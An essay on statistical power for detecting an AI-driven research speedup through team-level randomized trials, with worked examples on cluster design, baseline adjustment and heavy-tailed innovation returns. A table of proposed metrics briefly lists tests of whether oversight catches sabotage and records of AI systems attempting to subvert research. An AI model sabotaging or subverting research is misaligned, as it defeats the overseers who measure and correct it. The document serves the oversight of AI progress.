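# Detecting an AI-driven research speedup with few teams and rare large results

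## The question and the example used throughout

Artificial intelligence research and development (AI R&D) is the work of building and improving AI systems. It includes choosing ideas, writing code to test them, running experiments on large computers and analysing the results. The companies that build the most capable systems now use AI tools for part of this work, mainly coding agents, which write, run and correct programs with little supervision. A *speedup* is the factor by which such tools increase research output per unit of time. If a team used to finish three useful improvements a year and now finishes six because of the tools, the speedup is 2x.

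The size of that factor matters outside the company too. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes possible effects of faster research. The benefits of AI would arrive sooner, but so would its destructive uses, possibly before the defences against them. Safety research might fall behind capability research, because safety is harder to measure. People who check the work of AI systems would have more to check. AI companies have also included thresholds for accelerated research in their safety policies, and they cannot apply these without some estimate of the speedup.

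It is hard to estimate how much AI speeds up research. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, judged that Anthropic was developing its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish broadly agreed, but wrote in a post that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the company's research (quoted in ETV Bharat, 2026, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*).

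### What one could measure

Chan and colleagues propose fourteen metrics and classify five of them as relevant to the pace of AI progress. The other nine track how much of the work AI does and how well people oversee it.

| Kind of metric | Bears on the pace of progress | Bears on automation or oversight only |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments on AI systems | AI scores on research tasks; trials comparing people, AI systems and mixed teams; compute efficiency | Tests of whether oversight catches sabotage; tests for misaligned behaviour |
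| Staff surveys | Self-reported use of AI and gains from it | AI involvement in high-stakes decisions |
| Records of daily work | None | Researchers' use of time; defects in AI-made output; attempts by AI systems to subvert research |
| Organisational data | Number of researchers and the spread of their performance | Division of compute among activities; compute's share of R&D spending; lists of what AI systems may do without approval |

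The amount of automation is a poor guide to the speedup. A lab could automate nearly every task and still be held up by one it had not, such as deciding which direction to pursue. Chan and colleagues warn that the metrics would then show heavy automation and little acceleration. Similarly, code counts can overstate the speedup. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, points out that this does not mean eight times as much research, since coding is only part of the job. He still concludes that each researcher's output more than doubled, assuming a line of code is worth what it was before 2025, though others at METR disagree with him.

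Two of the five come closest to measuring a speedup. One is the comparison trial, in which some participants do AI research tasks with AI, others do them without it, and AI systems do them alone. Chan and colleagues rate its feasibility as moderate. Skilled machine-learning engineers are expensive to recruit, all the groups need matching tasks, and somebody has to set rules for how people and AI systems work together. Results carry over badly from one year to the next because human participants differ in skill. The choice of tasks can also decide the outcome, because well-defined work favours AI systems on their own, while vague and lengthy problems favour collaboration. A more basic limit is that test tasks leave out much of what makes research slow, including unclear goals, long horizons and coordination between projects, so showing that people finish tasks faster doesn't establish that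 the lab's research is faster.

Compute efficiency is at the other end, close to what the lab ultimately wants. It is the reduction in compute, the number of arithmetic operations, needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If this year's methods reach last year's score with half the compute, efficiency has improved 2x. Chan and colleagues rate this metric's feasibility as moderate to high, since labs can work partly from data they already have, though a good estimate may require training models that will never be used. The metric's main weakness is that it does not show what caused an improvement, because better algorithms, better data and larger training runs can all raise the figure, with or without AI tools. The size of an improvement may also depend on the amount of compute at which it is measured. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison in which the transformer, the network design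 behind today's language models, beat an older design by 6.3x at 10^15 operations and by 26x at 3·10^16.

### Assigning whole teams

A *team trial* combines the strengths of both. The lab randomly assigns AI tools to some of its research teams and, after some months, compares the teams on an outcome that matters, such as their contributions to compute efficiency. Because the assignment is random, the lab can attribute a systematic difference in outcomes to the tools.

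Randomizing individual researchers rather than whole teams would give the trial many more participants, but members of a team share code, ideas and results. Suppose one researcher uses an AI agent to write a faster data-loading program, and a colleague without AI tools then runs it. The colleague's output also rises, so the gap between them shrinks and the trial understates the tools' effect. Statisticians call this contamination or spillover. It violates an assumption of the usual analysis, described in *Embracing Spillover* (2026), that each participant's outcome depends only on that participant's own assignment.

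Contamination alone may not justify assigning groups. Hemming and Taljaard (2023), in *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial*, advise researchers to prefer individual assignment wherever they can. They argue that contamination at least has a predictable effect, since it pulls the estimate towards zero, and that a trial that can measure it can often compensate with a modest increase in participants. They accept group assignment as necessary when the treatment itself acts on the group. An AI agent that edits a team's shared code is such a treatment. Another reason to assign teams in research is that, as Chan and colleagues observe, it is inherently difficult to credit a collaborative result to one person, and the team is often the smallest unit that has a result.

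A group that a trial assigns as one unit, and whose members' results are related, is a *cluster*. In a trial of a teaching method the cluster might be a school, pupils and all; here it is a research team. Clusters come at a price, which Chaplin and Dwan (2023), in *Cluster-randomized controlled trials*, express as a "design effect":

design effect = 1 + (M − 1) × ICC

M is the number of people in a cluster. The intracluster correlation coefficient (ICC) measures how alike they are, from 0 (no more alike than strangers) to 1 (identical). Dividing the number of participants by the design effect gives the number of independent participants who would provide the same information. For teams of 10 with an ICC of 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so 400 researchers count as about 73. If each team shares a single result, the ICC is 1 and the 400 count as 40. An analyst who treats all 400 as independent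 will report far more certainty than the data support.

Assigning whole teams also doesn't stop one team from borrowing from another. Trial organisers try to prevent this by keeping the clusters apart. *Welfare-Maximizing Pooled Testing* (2022) reports a trial of pooled testing for infection that randomly assigned whole research working groups and kept the two sides in different offices, floors or even buildings. Physical separation would do little to stop borrowing between teams that commit code to the same repository.

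### Five statistical terms

Suppose a lab sets up ten pairs of similar projects and gives AI tools to one project in each pair, chosen by coin toss. In nine of the ten pairs, the project with tools finishes first. If the tools made no difference, either project in a pair would be equally likely to finish first, and a split at least as lopsided as nine to one, in either direction, would occur in 22 of the 1,024 possible outcomes, or 2.1% of the time. That 2.1% is the *p-value*, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the tools had no effect and every other assumption of the analysis held. By convention, a result is *statistically significant* when its p-value is 0.05 or less. Eight wins out of ten would give a p-value of 0.11, which is not significant.

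*Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists 25 ways people misread such figures, two of which matter a great deal here. The calculation of a p-value assumes that only luck was at work, so a p-value of 0.02 does not mean a 2% chance that luck produced the result. The eight-out-of-ten result does not show that the tools failed, because ten pairs may be too few to tell. The 2.1% also depends on the "other assumptions", and it would mean nothing if the lab picked its ten pairs after seeing which ones had gone well.

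A 95% *confidence interval* is, roughly, the range of effect sizes that the data do not contradict at the 0.05 level. For example, a trial might estimate a speedup of 1.4x with an interval from 0.9x to 2.2x, which is compatible with tools that slow research down a little and with tools that more than double its speed. Over many sound studies, 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true value. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* gathers surveys showing that many people misread the 95% as the probability that a particular interval contains the true value.

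The *power* of a study design is the probability that the study will find a significant effect when an effect of a given size exists. A study with 80% power to detect a 2x speedup would get a significant result four times in five at a lab whose true speedup is 2x. Greenland and colleagues calculate that two such studies would both reach significance 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), and that only one of them would 32% of the time. Two sound studies of a real effect will therefore seem to contradict each other about a third of the time.

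Averages of research results can also mislead because the results have a *heavy tail*, meaning that a few very large values supply much of the total. Heights don't have a heavy tail, since the tallest of ten people accounts for little more than a tenth of their combined height. But if nine teams each cut the lab's compute needs by 1% and a tenth team cuts them by 20%, the tenth team supplies 20 of the 29 percentage points.

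The *lag* is the time from the start of a project to the date when its result can be measured. If a team begins work on a new training method in March, gets promising small-scale results by July and confirms the gain only when a large training run finishes in November, the lag is eight months. Large runs are slow to arrange because, according to Chan and colleagues, they need reserved hardware and months of planning.

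### Forty teams, twelve months

The example is a hypothetical lab with 400 researchers in 40 teams of 10, and all its figures are invented. The lab gives AI tools to 20 randomly chosen teams and asks the other 20 to work without them for 12 months. At the end, it trains models with and without each team's changes to measure the team's contribution to compute efficiency, meaning the percentage by which those changes cut the compute needed to reach a fixed performance.

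Teams differ a lot in what they contribute, even when they all work the same way. In the example, the natural logarithm of a team's contribution has a standard deviation of 0.8 across teams. Logarithms are convenient here because a 2x speedup, which doubles a team's contribution, adds 0.69 to the logarithm whether the team is strong or weak. A team one standard deviation above the median contributes about 2.2 times as much as the median team, since e^0.8 is about 2.2. If the median team cuts compute needs by 2%, a team one standard deviation above it cuts them by about 4.5%, and a team two above cuts them by about 10%.

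The example makes a speedup easier to detect than it would be in a real lab. It assumes that the lab can credit every gain to the right team, that tools multiply every team's output by the same factor, and that no team ends the year with zero output, because zero has no logarithm. Even so, if the logarithms of output follow a bell curve, then in half of all random pairs of teams without tools, the better team's output will be more than 2.1 times the other's. A doubling from AI tools is therefore smaller than many of the gaps that already exist between teams without them.

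The first difficulty is the number of units. The lab employs 400 researchers but has only 40 results to compare. Many medical trials that randomize by cluster have fewer units than that. The *Ottawa Statement on the Ethical Design and Conduct of Cluster Randomized Trials* cites a review of 300 published cluster trials in which the median trial had 21 clusters. But Hemming and Taljaard recommend special corrections below about 40 clusters, and they point out that adding clusters raises power more than enlarging them does. For a lab, adding another 40 teams is harder than hiring more people into the teams it has.

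With the spread assumed here, the best four of the 40 teams supply roughly a third of the lab's gains for the year. Even if the tools do nothing, random assignment puts at least three of those four teams in the same group about 60% of the time, and all four about 10% of the time. That group then looks faster. Real research may be even more uneven, since a breakthrough can follow long stretches without results.

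Results also arrive eight months after a project starts, so a 12-month trial can count only the projects that teams began in its first four months. Much of what the lab measures will come from work that started before teams were randomly assigned and used the tools only at the end. The lab could wait another year for the remaining results, but by then its teams would be using newer tools than the ones it set out to test.

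## The smallest speedup a few dozen teams can show

At the end of its trial, the hypothetical lab has one number for each of its 40 teams, the logarithm of the team's contribution to compute efficiency. The lab subtracts the average for the 20 teams without AI tools from the average for the 20 teams with them. The *minimum detectable speedup* is the smallest true speedup for which a trial design would give a significant result 80% of the time. It depends mainly on how many teams there are and how much they differ.

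### From the spread of teams to a speedup

Even if the tools do nothing, the two averages will differ by chance. A single team's log output has a standard deviation (SD) of 0.8, so the average of 20 teams has a standard deviation of 0.8/√20, or 0.18. Subtracting one such average from another adds their variances, and the difference ends up with a standard deviation of 0.25. This figure is the *standard error*. For any even split of the teams it is:

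standard error = 2 × SD / √(number of teams)

The lab has to estimate the spread from the same 40 teams, so it sets the threshold for significance with the t distribution, a bell-shaped curve with slightly fatter tails than the normal one. The tails get fatter as the degrees of freedom fall, and here there are 38 (40 teams minus the two averages). A difference is significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test if it exceeds 2.02 standard errors, which is 0.51. Since e^0.51 is 1.67, the teams with tools must appear to produce at least 1.67 times as much as the others.

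A true speedup of exactly 1.67x would not be enough for 80% power, because luck would push the estimate below the threshold about half the time. The true effect has to lie another 0.85 standard errors higher, since about 80% of a t distribution lies above −0.85. That makes 2.88 standard errors in total, or 0.728, and e^0.728 is 2.07. The lab's minimum detectable speedup is therefore about 2.1x. As a formula:

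minimum detectable speedup = exp[(t for significance + t for power) × 2 × SD / √(number of teams)]

Most power calculations take this form, according to *Panel Data and Experimental Design* (Burlig, Preonas and Woerman, 2019). The exponential is there only because the lab works in logarithms.

| Teams | Standard error at SD 0.8 | Sum of the two t values | Detectable at SD 0.4 | Detectable at SD 0.8 | Detectable at SD 1.2 |
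|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.46 | 3.11 | 2.0x | 4.2x | 8.6x |
| 24 | 0.33 | 2.93 | 1.6x | 2.6x | 4.2x |
| 40 | 0.25 | 2.88 | 1.4x | 2.1x | 3.0x |
| 80 | 0.18 | 2.84 | 1.3x | 1.7x | 2.1x |

The sum of the t values hardly changes beyond 40 teams. In *Using Covariates to Improve Precision*, a study of trials that randomize schools, Bloom, Richburg-Hayes and Black (2005) put the sum at about 2.8 for large trials and note that it climbs quickly below ten clusters. Most of the improvement down each column comes from the square root. Halving the spread does as much as quadrupling the number of teams, so a lab with an SD of 0.8 would need about 160 teams to detect the 1.4x speedup that a lab with an SD of 0.4 can detect with 40. At an SD of 0.8, detecting a 1.5x speedup takes about 125 teams, and detecting a 1.2x speedup takes about 600.

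The 2.1x minimum is a convention, and smaller speedups sometimes reach significance. With 40 teams, the lab would detect a true 2x speedup about 76% of the time and a true 1.5x speedup about 35% of the time. But any significant estimate would be at least 1.67x, so it would overstate a true 1.5x speedup. An estimate of exactly 1.5x would have a 95% confidence interval from 0.9x to 2.5x, which is too wide to help much in deciding whether the lab has crossed a safety threshold.

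The table's figures also depend on knowing the spread. A lab would have to estimate it, perhaps from last year's results, and 40 teams give only a rough estimate. If those results gave an SD of 0.8, the 95% confidence interval for the true SD would run from about 0.66 to 1.03, and the minimum detectable speedup could be anywhere from 1.8x to 2.5x. Using logarithms helps by keeping one enormous result from dominating an average. If the lab compared raw contributions instead, and these had a heavy enough tail, their variance would be infinite and the formula wouldn't work.

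### Choices that raise or lower the threshold

A lab may be unwilling to take tools away from half its teams. Bloom and colleagues show that a moderately uneven split reduces sensitivity only a little. If 12 of the 40 teams go without tools instead of 20, the detectable effect in logarithms grows by 9%, and the minimum detectable speedup rises from 2.1x to 2.2x. The minimum then rises faster, to 2.5x with eight teams going without tools and 3.4x with four. Bloom and colleagues still recommend giving the treatment to between 40% and 60% of clusters, because uneven designs are less robust when the data break the assumptions of the analysis.

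A stricter standard of evidence also raises the smallest speedup the lab can detect. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets a significance level of 0.005 for novel causal claims, instead of the usual 0.05. At the 0.005 level, the lab's 40 teams could detect only speedups of at least 2.6x, and detecting a 2.1x speedup would take nearly 70 teams. At the usual level, a one-sided test, which looks only for a speedup, would lower the smallest detectable speedup from 2.1x to 1.9x. The lab could not then conclude that the tools had slowed its teams down.

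### More people or more teams

The 40 teams contain 400 people, and a study could collect data on all of them. How much this adds depends on the intracluster correlation, which Bloom and colleagues define as the share of the total variance among individuals that lies between clusters (here, the teams).

Leslie Kish introduced the design effect, and Donner and colleagues later used it to calculate sample sizes for cluster trials (*Unified and Simple Sample Size Calculations for Individual or Cluster Randomized Trials*, 2025). With teams of 10 and a within-team correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so 400 researchers provide about as much information as 108 independent ones.

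If the lab doubles its staff to 800 by adding people to its existing 40 teams, the design effect rises to 6.7 and the effective sample size rises only from 108 to 119 independent researchers. If it forms 40 new teams of 10 instead, the effective sample size doubles to 216. With 40 teams, the effective sample size can't exceed 40/0.3, or about 133, however many people the lab hires.

The same arithmetic applies to the speedup if a team's log output is the average of its members'. About 81% of the variance between team results would come from lasting differences between teams, and the rest from individual variation that larger teams average away. Doubling the size of every team would lower the minimum detectable speedup from 2.07x to 2.00x, and no increase in team size could lower it below 1.9x. Doubling the number of teams would lower it to 1.7x. These figures are for teams of equal size.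 If team sizes varied with a standard deviation of half their mean, the 400 researchers would be equivalent to about 90 independent ones instead of 108.

Health researchers have run into this limit. *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials* (Hemming, Girling and colleagues, 2011) describes plans for a trial in the West Midlands of England in which lay workers would encourage new mothers to breastfeed. The number of midwifery teams in the region was fixed at 40, though each team could enrol as many women as it liked. The planners hoped to raise the share of mothers still breastfeeding at six weeks from 40% to 50%. Assigning women individually would have required 385 in each group for 80% power.

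Hemming and colleagues give a quick check for whether larger clusters can make up for having few of them. The check multiplies the number of people each group would need under individual assignment by the intracluster correlation. If the product is larger than the number of clusters in each group, no cluster size will be large enough. At a correlation of 0.005, the lowest estimate from similar trials, the product is about 2, well under the 20 teams available, and 22 women per team would be enough. At the highest estimate, 0.07, the product is about 27, so no team size would be enough. The smallest change the trial could then detect was from 40% to 52%, which required 189 women per team.

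Under the same assumptions as before, a trial at the AI lab that assigned researchers individually would need about 165 in each group to find a 1.5x speedup. Multiplying by 0.3 gives 50, so the lab would need at least 50 teams in each group, however large the teams are, but it has 20.

Hemming and colleagues strongly discourage planners from lowering their estimate of the correlation until the design looks feasible, because this will probably leave the trial underpowered. Planners may be tempted to do the same with the 0.8. Assuming 0.6 instead would lower the minimum detectable speedup to about 1.7x without any change in the lab.

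### Using what teams did before the trial

The easiest improvement is to use each team's past output, because some of the difference between teams existed before the trial. *Baseline adjustment* fits a regression line that predicts each team's log output this year from last year's, subtracts the prediction, and compares the two groups on what remains. If past output explains a share R² of the variance between teams, the standard error is multiplied by √(1 − R²). When it explains half, the smallest detectable speedup falls from 2.1x to 1.7x, the same gain as adding 40 teams.

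Bloom and colleagues examined test scores from five American urban school districts. After adjusting for earlier scores, a trial needed about half as many elementary schools, a fifth as many middle schools and a tenth as many high schools. A school's average from the previous year, which is easy to get, worked as well as scores for each pupil, and adding further years helped only slightly. The adjustment also worked when the earlier and later tests were different, so a lab that has changed how it measures compute efficiency could still have a usable record.

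*Matched pairs* use the same information at the start of the trial. The lab ranks its teams by past output, pairs the first with the second, the third with the fourth and so on, and tosses a coin within each pair. *Optimality of Matched-Pair Designs in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2022) shows that pairing neighbours in this ranking is the best way to stratify a trial in an important special case. *Geographic pair-matching in large-scale cluster randomized trials* shows that if the outcomes of paired clusters have a correlation of r, pairing multiplies the variance of the difference by (1 − r).

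Pairing cuts the degrees of freedom from 38 to 19, because the analysis uses one difference from each of the 20 pairs. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), an experiment on AI code editing, uses the formula for paired data, which multiplies the sum of the two t values by the standard deviation of the differences and divides by the square root of the number of pairs. With 40 teams, the loss of degrees of freedom matters little, and a within-pair correlation above 0.05 makes up for it. With 12 teams in six pairs, matching that produced no correlation would raise the minimum detectable speedup from 4.2x to 5.0x, and the correlation would have to exceed 0.21 for pairing to help.

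Martin and colleagues proposed a similar rule in 1993, that a trial with ten or fewer pairs should use matching only if its planners are confident of a correlation of at least 0.2. *The Essential Role of Pair Matching in Cluster-Randomized Experiments* (2009) disputes this rule. Using data from an evaluation of health insurance in Mexico, it finds that matching can be worthwhile with as few as three pairs. But much of that gain came from accounting for large differences in cluster size, which would help less with research teams of about 10 people each.

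A third option is to compare growth, subtracting each team's output last year from its output this year. This is the riskiest of the three, though it seems the most natural. The table compares the methods for 40 teams and an SD of 0.8, at different correlations between a team's log output in one year and the next. The row for matched pairs assumes perfect matches.

| Method | Correlation 0.3 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.7 | Correlation 0.9 |
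|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore past output | 2.1x | 2.1x | 2.1x | 2.1x |
| Subtract past output | 2.4x | 2.1x | 1.8x | 1.4x |
| Adjust for past output | 2.0x | 1.9x | 1.7x | 1.4x |
| Pair teams by past output | 2.0x | 1.9x | 1.7x | 1.4x |

At a correlation of 0.3, subtracting last year's results is worse than ignoring them, because it brings last year's luck into this year's comparison. Adjusting and pairing give nearly the same figures because they use the same information, so doing both adds little.

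A research lab may belong nearer the left-hand column. School scores are stable because each is an average over many pupils, but a research team may have only one or two projects that matter in a year. A team that had a large win last year can't use that idea again, and its next large win may take three years or never come. Past output might therefore predict a team's routine improvements fairly well and its large wins hardly at all. People also move between teams, and teams may already have used AI tools during the baseline year, in which case their record reflects the treatment as well as their ability. A lab can check the correlation in its own past data before it commits to a design.

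### Measuring the same teams for longer

A lab with only 40 teams can detect a smaller speedup by measuring each team more than once. McKenzie (2012) argues in *Beyond baseline and follow-up* that repeated measurements are worthwhile for outcomes that are noisy and only loosely related from one period to the next, such as the profits of small firms, because averaging them reduces the noise. Research output is probably such an outcome. If the trial runs for a second year and the correlation between a team's output in the two years is 0.3, the variance of the two-year average is 65% of the one-year variance, and the minimum detectable speedup falls from 2.1x to 1.8x. At a correlation of 0.8, it falls only to 2.0x.

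The lab cannot get the same gain by splitting one year into twelve monthly measurements. McKenzie points out in *Collecting more rounds of data to boost power*, a post on the World Bank's Development Impact blog, that three monthly profit figures give the same power as one accurate figure for the whole quarter. The gain comes from covering more time or reducing measurement error. A lab that already trains models to measure each team's full-year contribution has little error left to reduce this way.

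A long trial is also easy to plan badly. The standard formula for repeated measurements assumes that a team's January result is as closely related to its December result as to its February result, but neighbouring months are usually more alike. Burlig and colleagues tested the formula on simulated and real data in which the relation fades with time, and found that it gave trials far more power than intended when there were few periods and far less when there were many. The problem is especially strong in a research lab, where one project can occupy a team for several months. A second year without tools would also be hard on the control teams, which would fall behind on work the lab needs.

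### A simulated panel of software teams

Given all this, it seems surprising that Alenezi (2026), in *How AI Changes DevOps Performance*, claims 12 teams are enough to detect an effect of AI. The claim comes from a simulation of how software teams release their work. Each team has eight developers who write changes. Reviewers check the changes in order, automatic tests catch some of the defects, and the team releases the changes to users in batches. In the simulation, AI tools speed up the writing, make changes larger and add defects. AI agents also repair failed tests and help with releases.

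Alenezi simulated 5,000 such teams for a year. 30% never adopted AI, and the rest adopted it in week 16, 24 or 32. The simulation ran each adopting team a second time without AI, using the same random numbers, so the true effect was known. Alenezi then drew 300 panels at each of several sizes, from 12 to 384 teams, and counted how often a standard method for staggered adoption detected the effect.

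| What the study looks for | True effect in the simulation | Teams | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| More frequent releases | About 21% | 12 | At least 0.98 |
| Higher share of releases that fail | About 4 percentage points | 48 | 0.89 |
| Different effect on failures in strong and weak teams | 2.8 against 5.6 points | 192 | 0.61 |
| Same | Same | 384 | 0.91 |

The 12 teams in the first row can detect a 21% effect with a power of 0.98, while those in the earlier calculation could detect nothing smaller than 4.2x. The simulated data are less noisy because the teams release software several times a week on a regular schedule and the method compares each team with its own past. By the formula above, the first row's power implies a spread of roughly 0.07, compared with 0.8 in the lab example. A lab could get such precision for something its teams do every day, but not for improvements that a team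 makes once or twice a year.

Measuring precisely is also of limited value if the quantity measured is the wrong one. In the weaker of two example teams that Alenezi examined, writing three-quarters of the changes with AI raised releases from 3.6 to 5.2 a week, but all of the increase was unplanned repair work. Planned releases stayed at 2.5 a week.

The last two rows of the table matter to a lab that wants to know which teams benefit. Comparing the effect in two halves of a sample doubles the standard error, because each half has fewer teams and the errors of both halves add up. In the simulation, the difference between the two kinds of team was also smaller than the average effect, 2.8 points against about 4.1. The required number of teams therefore rises by a factor of about (2 × 4.1/2.8)², or nearly nine, in line with Alenezi's increase from 48 teams to 384. With 40 teams, the lab's trial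 could reliably detect the difference only if the tools helped one kind of team more than four times as much as the other.

Even these numbers are optimistic. Alenezi's simulation assumes that the analyst knows exactly when each team adopted AI, that nearly a third of the teams never adopt it, that the panel covers thirteen four-week periods without measurement error, and that the real effects are as large as the modelled ones. It also assumes that a team's adoption date is unrelated to its unobserved qualities, but better-resourced teams may adopt first and would have improved faster anyway. None of the model's AI parameters was measured directly. Alenezi expects measurement error in real data to raise the required numbers, and recommends that organisations pool their data instead of studying only themselves, which would be hard for an AI lab that treats its research methods as trade secrets.

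## What rare large wins do to averages and comparisons

The calculations so far assumed that the best tenth of the hypothetical lab's teams, four of 40, produce about a third of its gains. Economists studying real inventions find that the top tenth usually account for much more than a third of the returns.

### How unequal research results are

Scherer, Harhoff and Kukies (2000), in *Uncertainty and the size distribution of rewards from innovation*, assembled eight data sets on what inventions and young technology companies earned. For each set they report the share of total value that went to the top 10%. They also estimate the *tail exponent*, which measures how quickly large values become rare and is lower for heavier tails. If the exponent is 1, results above any given size are twice as common as results above double that size, and if it is 2, they are four times as common.

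| Data set | Results | Share of value in the top 10% | Tail exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| German patents renewed to full term | 772 | 88% | 0.87 |
| US inventions patented in Germany | 222 | 81–85% | 0.43 |
| Patents licensed by Harvard | 118 | 84% | 0.71 |
| Patents licensed by six US universities, four separate years | 350–466 | 92–93% | 0.61–0.65 |
| Startups with venture funding, two samples | 383 and 670 | 62% and 59% | 0.97 and 0.90 |
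| Technology companies after going public | 110 | 62% | 0.82 |
| New drugs of the 1970s | 98 | 55% | 1.22 |
| New drugs of 1980–84 | 66 | 48% | 1.36 |

The exponents describe only about the most valuable quarter of each set, so they are estimated from few cases. The 1.36 for the later drugs comes from 17 drugs, too few to rule out a value below 1.

In one of these data sets, Scherer and colleagues tracked a hypothetical $1,000 investment in each of 110 companies that went public between 1983 and 1986. By the end of 1995 the $110,000 had become $534,580, about 7% more than it would have become in the NASDAQ index. Adobe, Concord Computing and Amgen accounted for 39% of that sum, and the other 107 companies trailed the index by a third. The researchers later noticed that their search had missed Microsoft, where $1,000 would have become $129,958. Adding that one company raises the lead over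 the index from 7% to 31%.

Failure alone does not produce this much inequality. In older data on corporate research projects, 57% met their technical goals, 65% of those reached the market, and 74% of those paid off. Scherer and colleagues simulated projects with these odds at each stage and the same potential profit. The top 10% earned only 24% of the total, and the tail exponent was 4.3. Real innovations must therefore differ in how much they are worth when they succeed. One possible reason is that random changes in value compound. If a company's value changes by a random percentage each month, the distribution of its logarithm approaches a bell curve and the gaps between companies widen. Among the 13 most valuable companies in the sample, the tail exponent fell from 1.25 in 1987 to 0.72 in 1995.

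The answer also depends on what one measures. In *The size distribution of innovations revisited*, Silverberg and Verspagen (2004) estimated an exponent of about 0.7 for the financial returns to patents, but between 3 and 5 for the number of citations from later patents. They agree with Scherer and colleagues that the distributions look roughly lognormal overall (the logarithms follow a bell curve), but argue that extreme values are more common than a lognormal allows. This matters because a lognormal distribution always has a finite variance, while a heavier-tailed one may not. Forty results are too few to settle the disagreement, because it concerns only the largest few.

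The data closest to a software company's daily work come from Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Its engineers evaluate changes with *A/B tests*, which randomly show users either the old or the new version. *A/B Testing* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2018) analysed 1,466 of these tests, which averaged about 19 million users each. The main outcome was the share of searches in which users found what they wanted. The average change improved it by 0.001%, with a standard deviation of 0.063% across changes, but the best change improved it by 1.5%, or 24 standard deviations. After allowing for measurement noise, the estimated tail exponent was 1.15 for this outcome and between 0.84 and 1.32 for three other short-run measures. A shorter overview, *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019), uses 1.31. *The inequality of A/B testing*,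 a marketing newsletter, quotes a later version of the research, in which the top 2% of ideas accounted for 74.8% of the historical gains.

Some of those outliers could be errors, since a bug in an experiment can produce a huge false gain. A few of these would make an ordinary distribution look heavy-tailed. Azevedo and colleagues dropped every experiment that showed signs of trouble, which reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it. They estimated exponents of about 4 for two long-run measures of how much people use Bing, though noise in these measures makes large effects hard to detect. They warn against extrapolating to newer products or other settings.

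None of these records comes from the research teams of a frontier AI lab. A patent is a single invention, while a team's year may contain several results that partly average out. Scherer and Harhoff (2000), in *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes*, doubt that averaging would help much, because with outcomes this skewed even large portfolios of projects keep substantial variability. If the lab's results were lognormal and as unequal as the later drugs, the least unequal data set in the table, the standard deviation of the logarithms would be about 1.2 instead of 0.8, and the minimum detectable speedup with 40 teams would rise from 2.1x to 3.1x. It would be 4.2x if the teams were as unequal as the 383 startups, and about 12x if they were as unequal as university patents.

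### What the tail exponent does to an average

The *Pareto distribution* is the simplest model of a heavy tail. If the smallest possible result is 1 and the tail exponent is α, the share of results larger than x is:

share above x = x^(−α)

With an exponent of 1.5, 35% of results are above 2, 3% are above 10 and 0.1% are above 100. The mean is 3 but the median is only 1.6. In a typical year the best of 40 teams would produce about 15. In one year out of ten the best team would produce more than 52, compared with an average yearly total of 120 for all 40 teams.

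A distribution of results has a finite mean only if its exponent α is above 1. If the results are sorted into ranges from 1 to 2, 2 to 4, 4 to 8 and so on, those in each range are twice as large as those in the range below but 2^α times rarer. Each range therefore contributes 2^(1−α) times as much to the mean as the one below it. At an exponent of 1.5 that factor is 0.71, and the contributions add up to 3. At an exponent of 1 the factor is 1, and the sum grows without limit. In the table of innovations above, every row except the drugs has an exponent of 1 or less.

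The variance depends on the squares of the results, which quadruple from one range to the next, so the factor becomes 2^(2−α). This is below 1 only if the exponent α is above 2. At α = 1.5 it is 1.41, so each range adds more to the variance than the one before, and the variance is infinite.

| Tail exponent | Share of total from the top 10% | Mean | Variance | Teams needed to halve the error of an average |
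|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22% | Finite | Finite | 4 times as many |
| 1.5 | 46% | Finite | Infinite | 8 times as many |
| 1.3 | 59% | Finite | Infinite | 20 times as many |
| 1.15 | 74% | Finite | Infinite | About 200 times as many |
| 1 or less | No fixed share | Infinite | Infinite | No number is enough |

The last column follows from the size of the largest result. When the variance is finite, the error in a total grows with the square root of the number of teams, so four times as many teams double the error in the total and halve the error in the average. When the exponent α is between 1 and 2, the largest result dominates the error and grows in proportion to n^(1/α), where n is the number of teams. At α = 1.5, eight times as many teams produce a largest result about four times as large (8^(2/3) = 4), and dividing by eight times as many teams halves the error in the average. For any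 α in this range, halving the error takes 2^(α/(α−1)) times as many teams.

The variance of the lab's results can't be infinite, because no team can cut compute needs by more than 100%. But teams would rarely reach that limit. If the median team cuts compute needs by 2% and the exponent is 1.5, the best of 40 teams would reach it about once in 18 years. In the other years, the lab's data would look as if there were no limit.

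Sasaki and Wang (2022), in *Non-Robustness of the Cluster-Robust Inference*, show that the usual standard errors for clustered data fail when cluster sizes have a tail exponent below 2. In an American survey of 4,808 men grouped by state, 629 came from California, and the exponent for the largest states was about 1.76. The same mathematics applies when the results themselves are heavy-tailed, so a lab that uses the usual standard errors anyway will get the wrong answer. Unequal group sizes can also distort a test. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied how many videos users of an online platform published, with 100 users in one group and 1,000 in the other. The test statistic didn't follow the standard normal distribution, so the stated false-positive rate was wrong. A lab that leaves only a few teams without AI tools would have a similar imbalance.

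Better tests help somewhat. *A More Robust t-Test* (Müller, 2020) describes one that models the largest and smallest observations separately from the rest. But Raghu Raj Bahadur and Leonard Savage proved in 1956 that, if an analyst assumes only that the mean is finite, a test of the mean with a false-alarm rate of at most 5% can never have more than 5% power, regardless of the number of observations or the size of the true difference.

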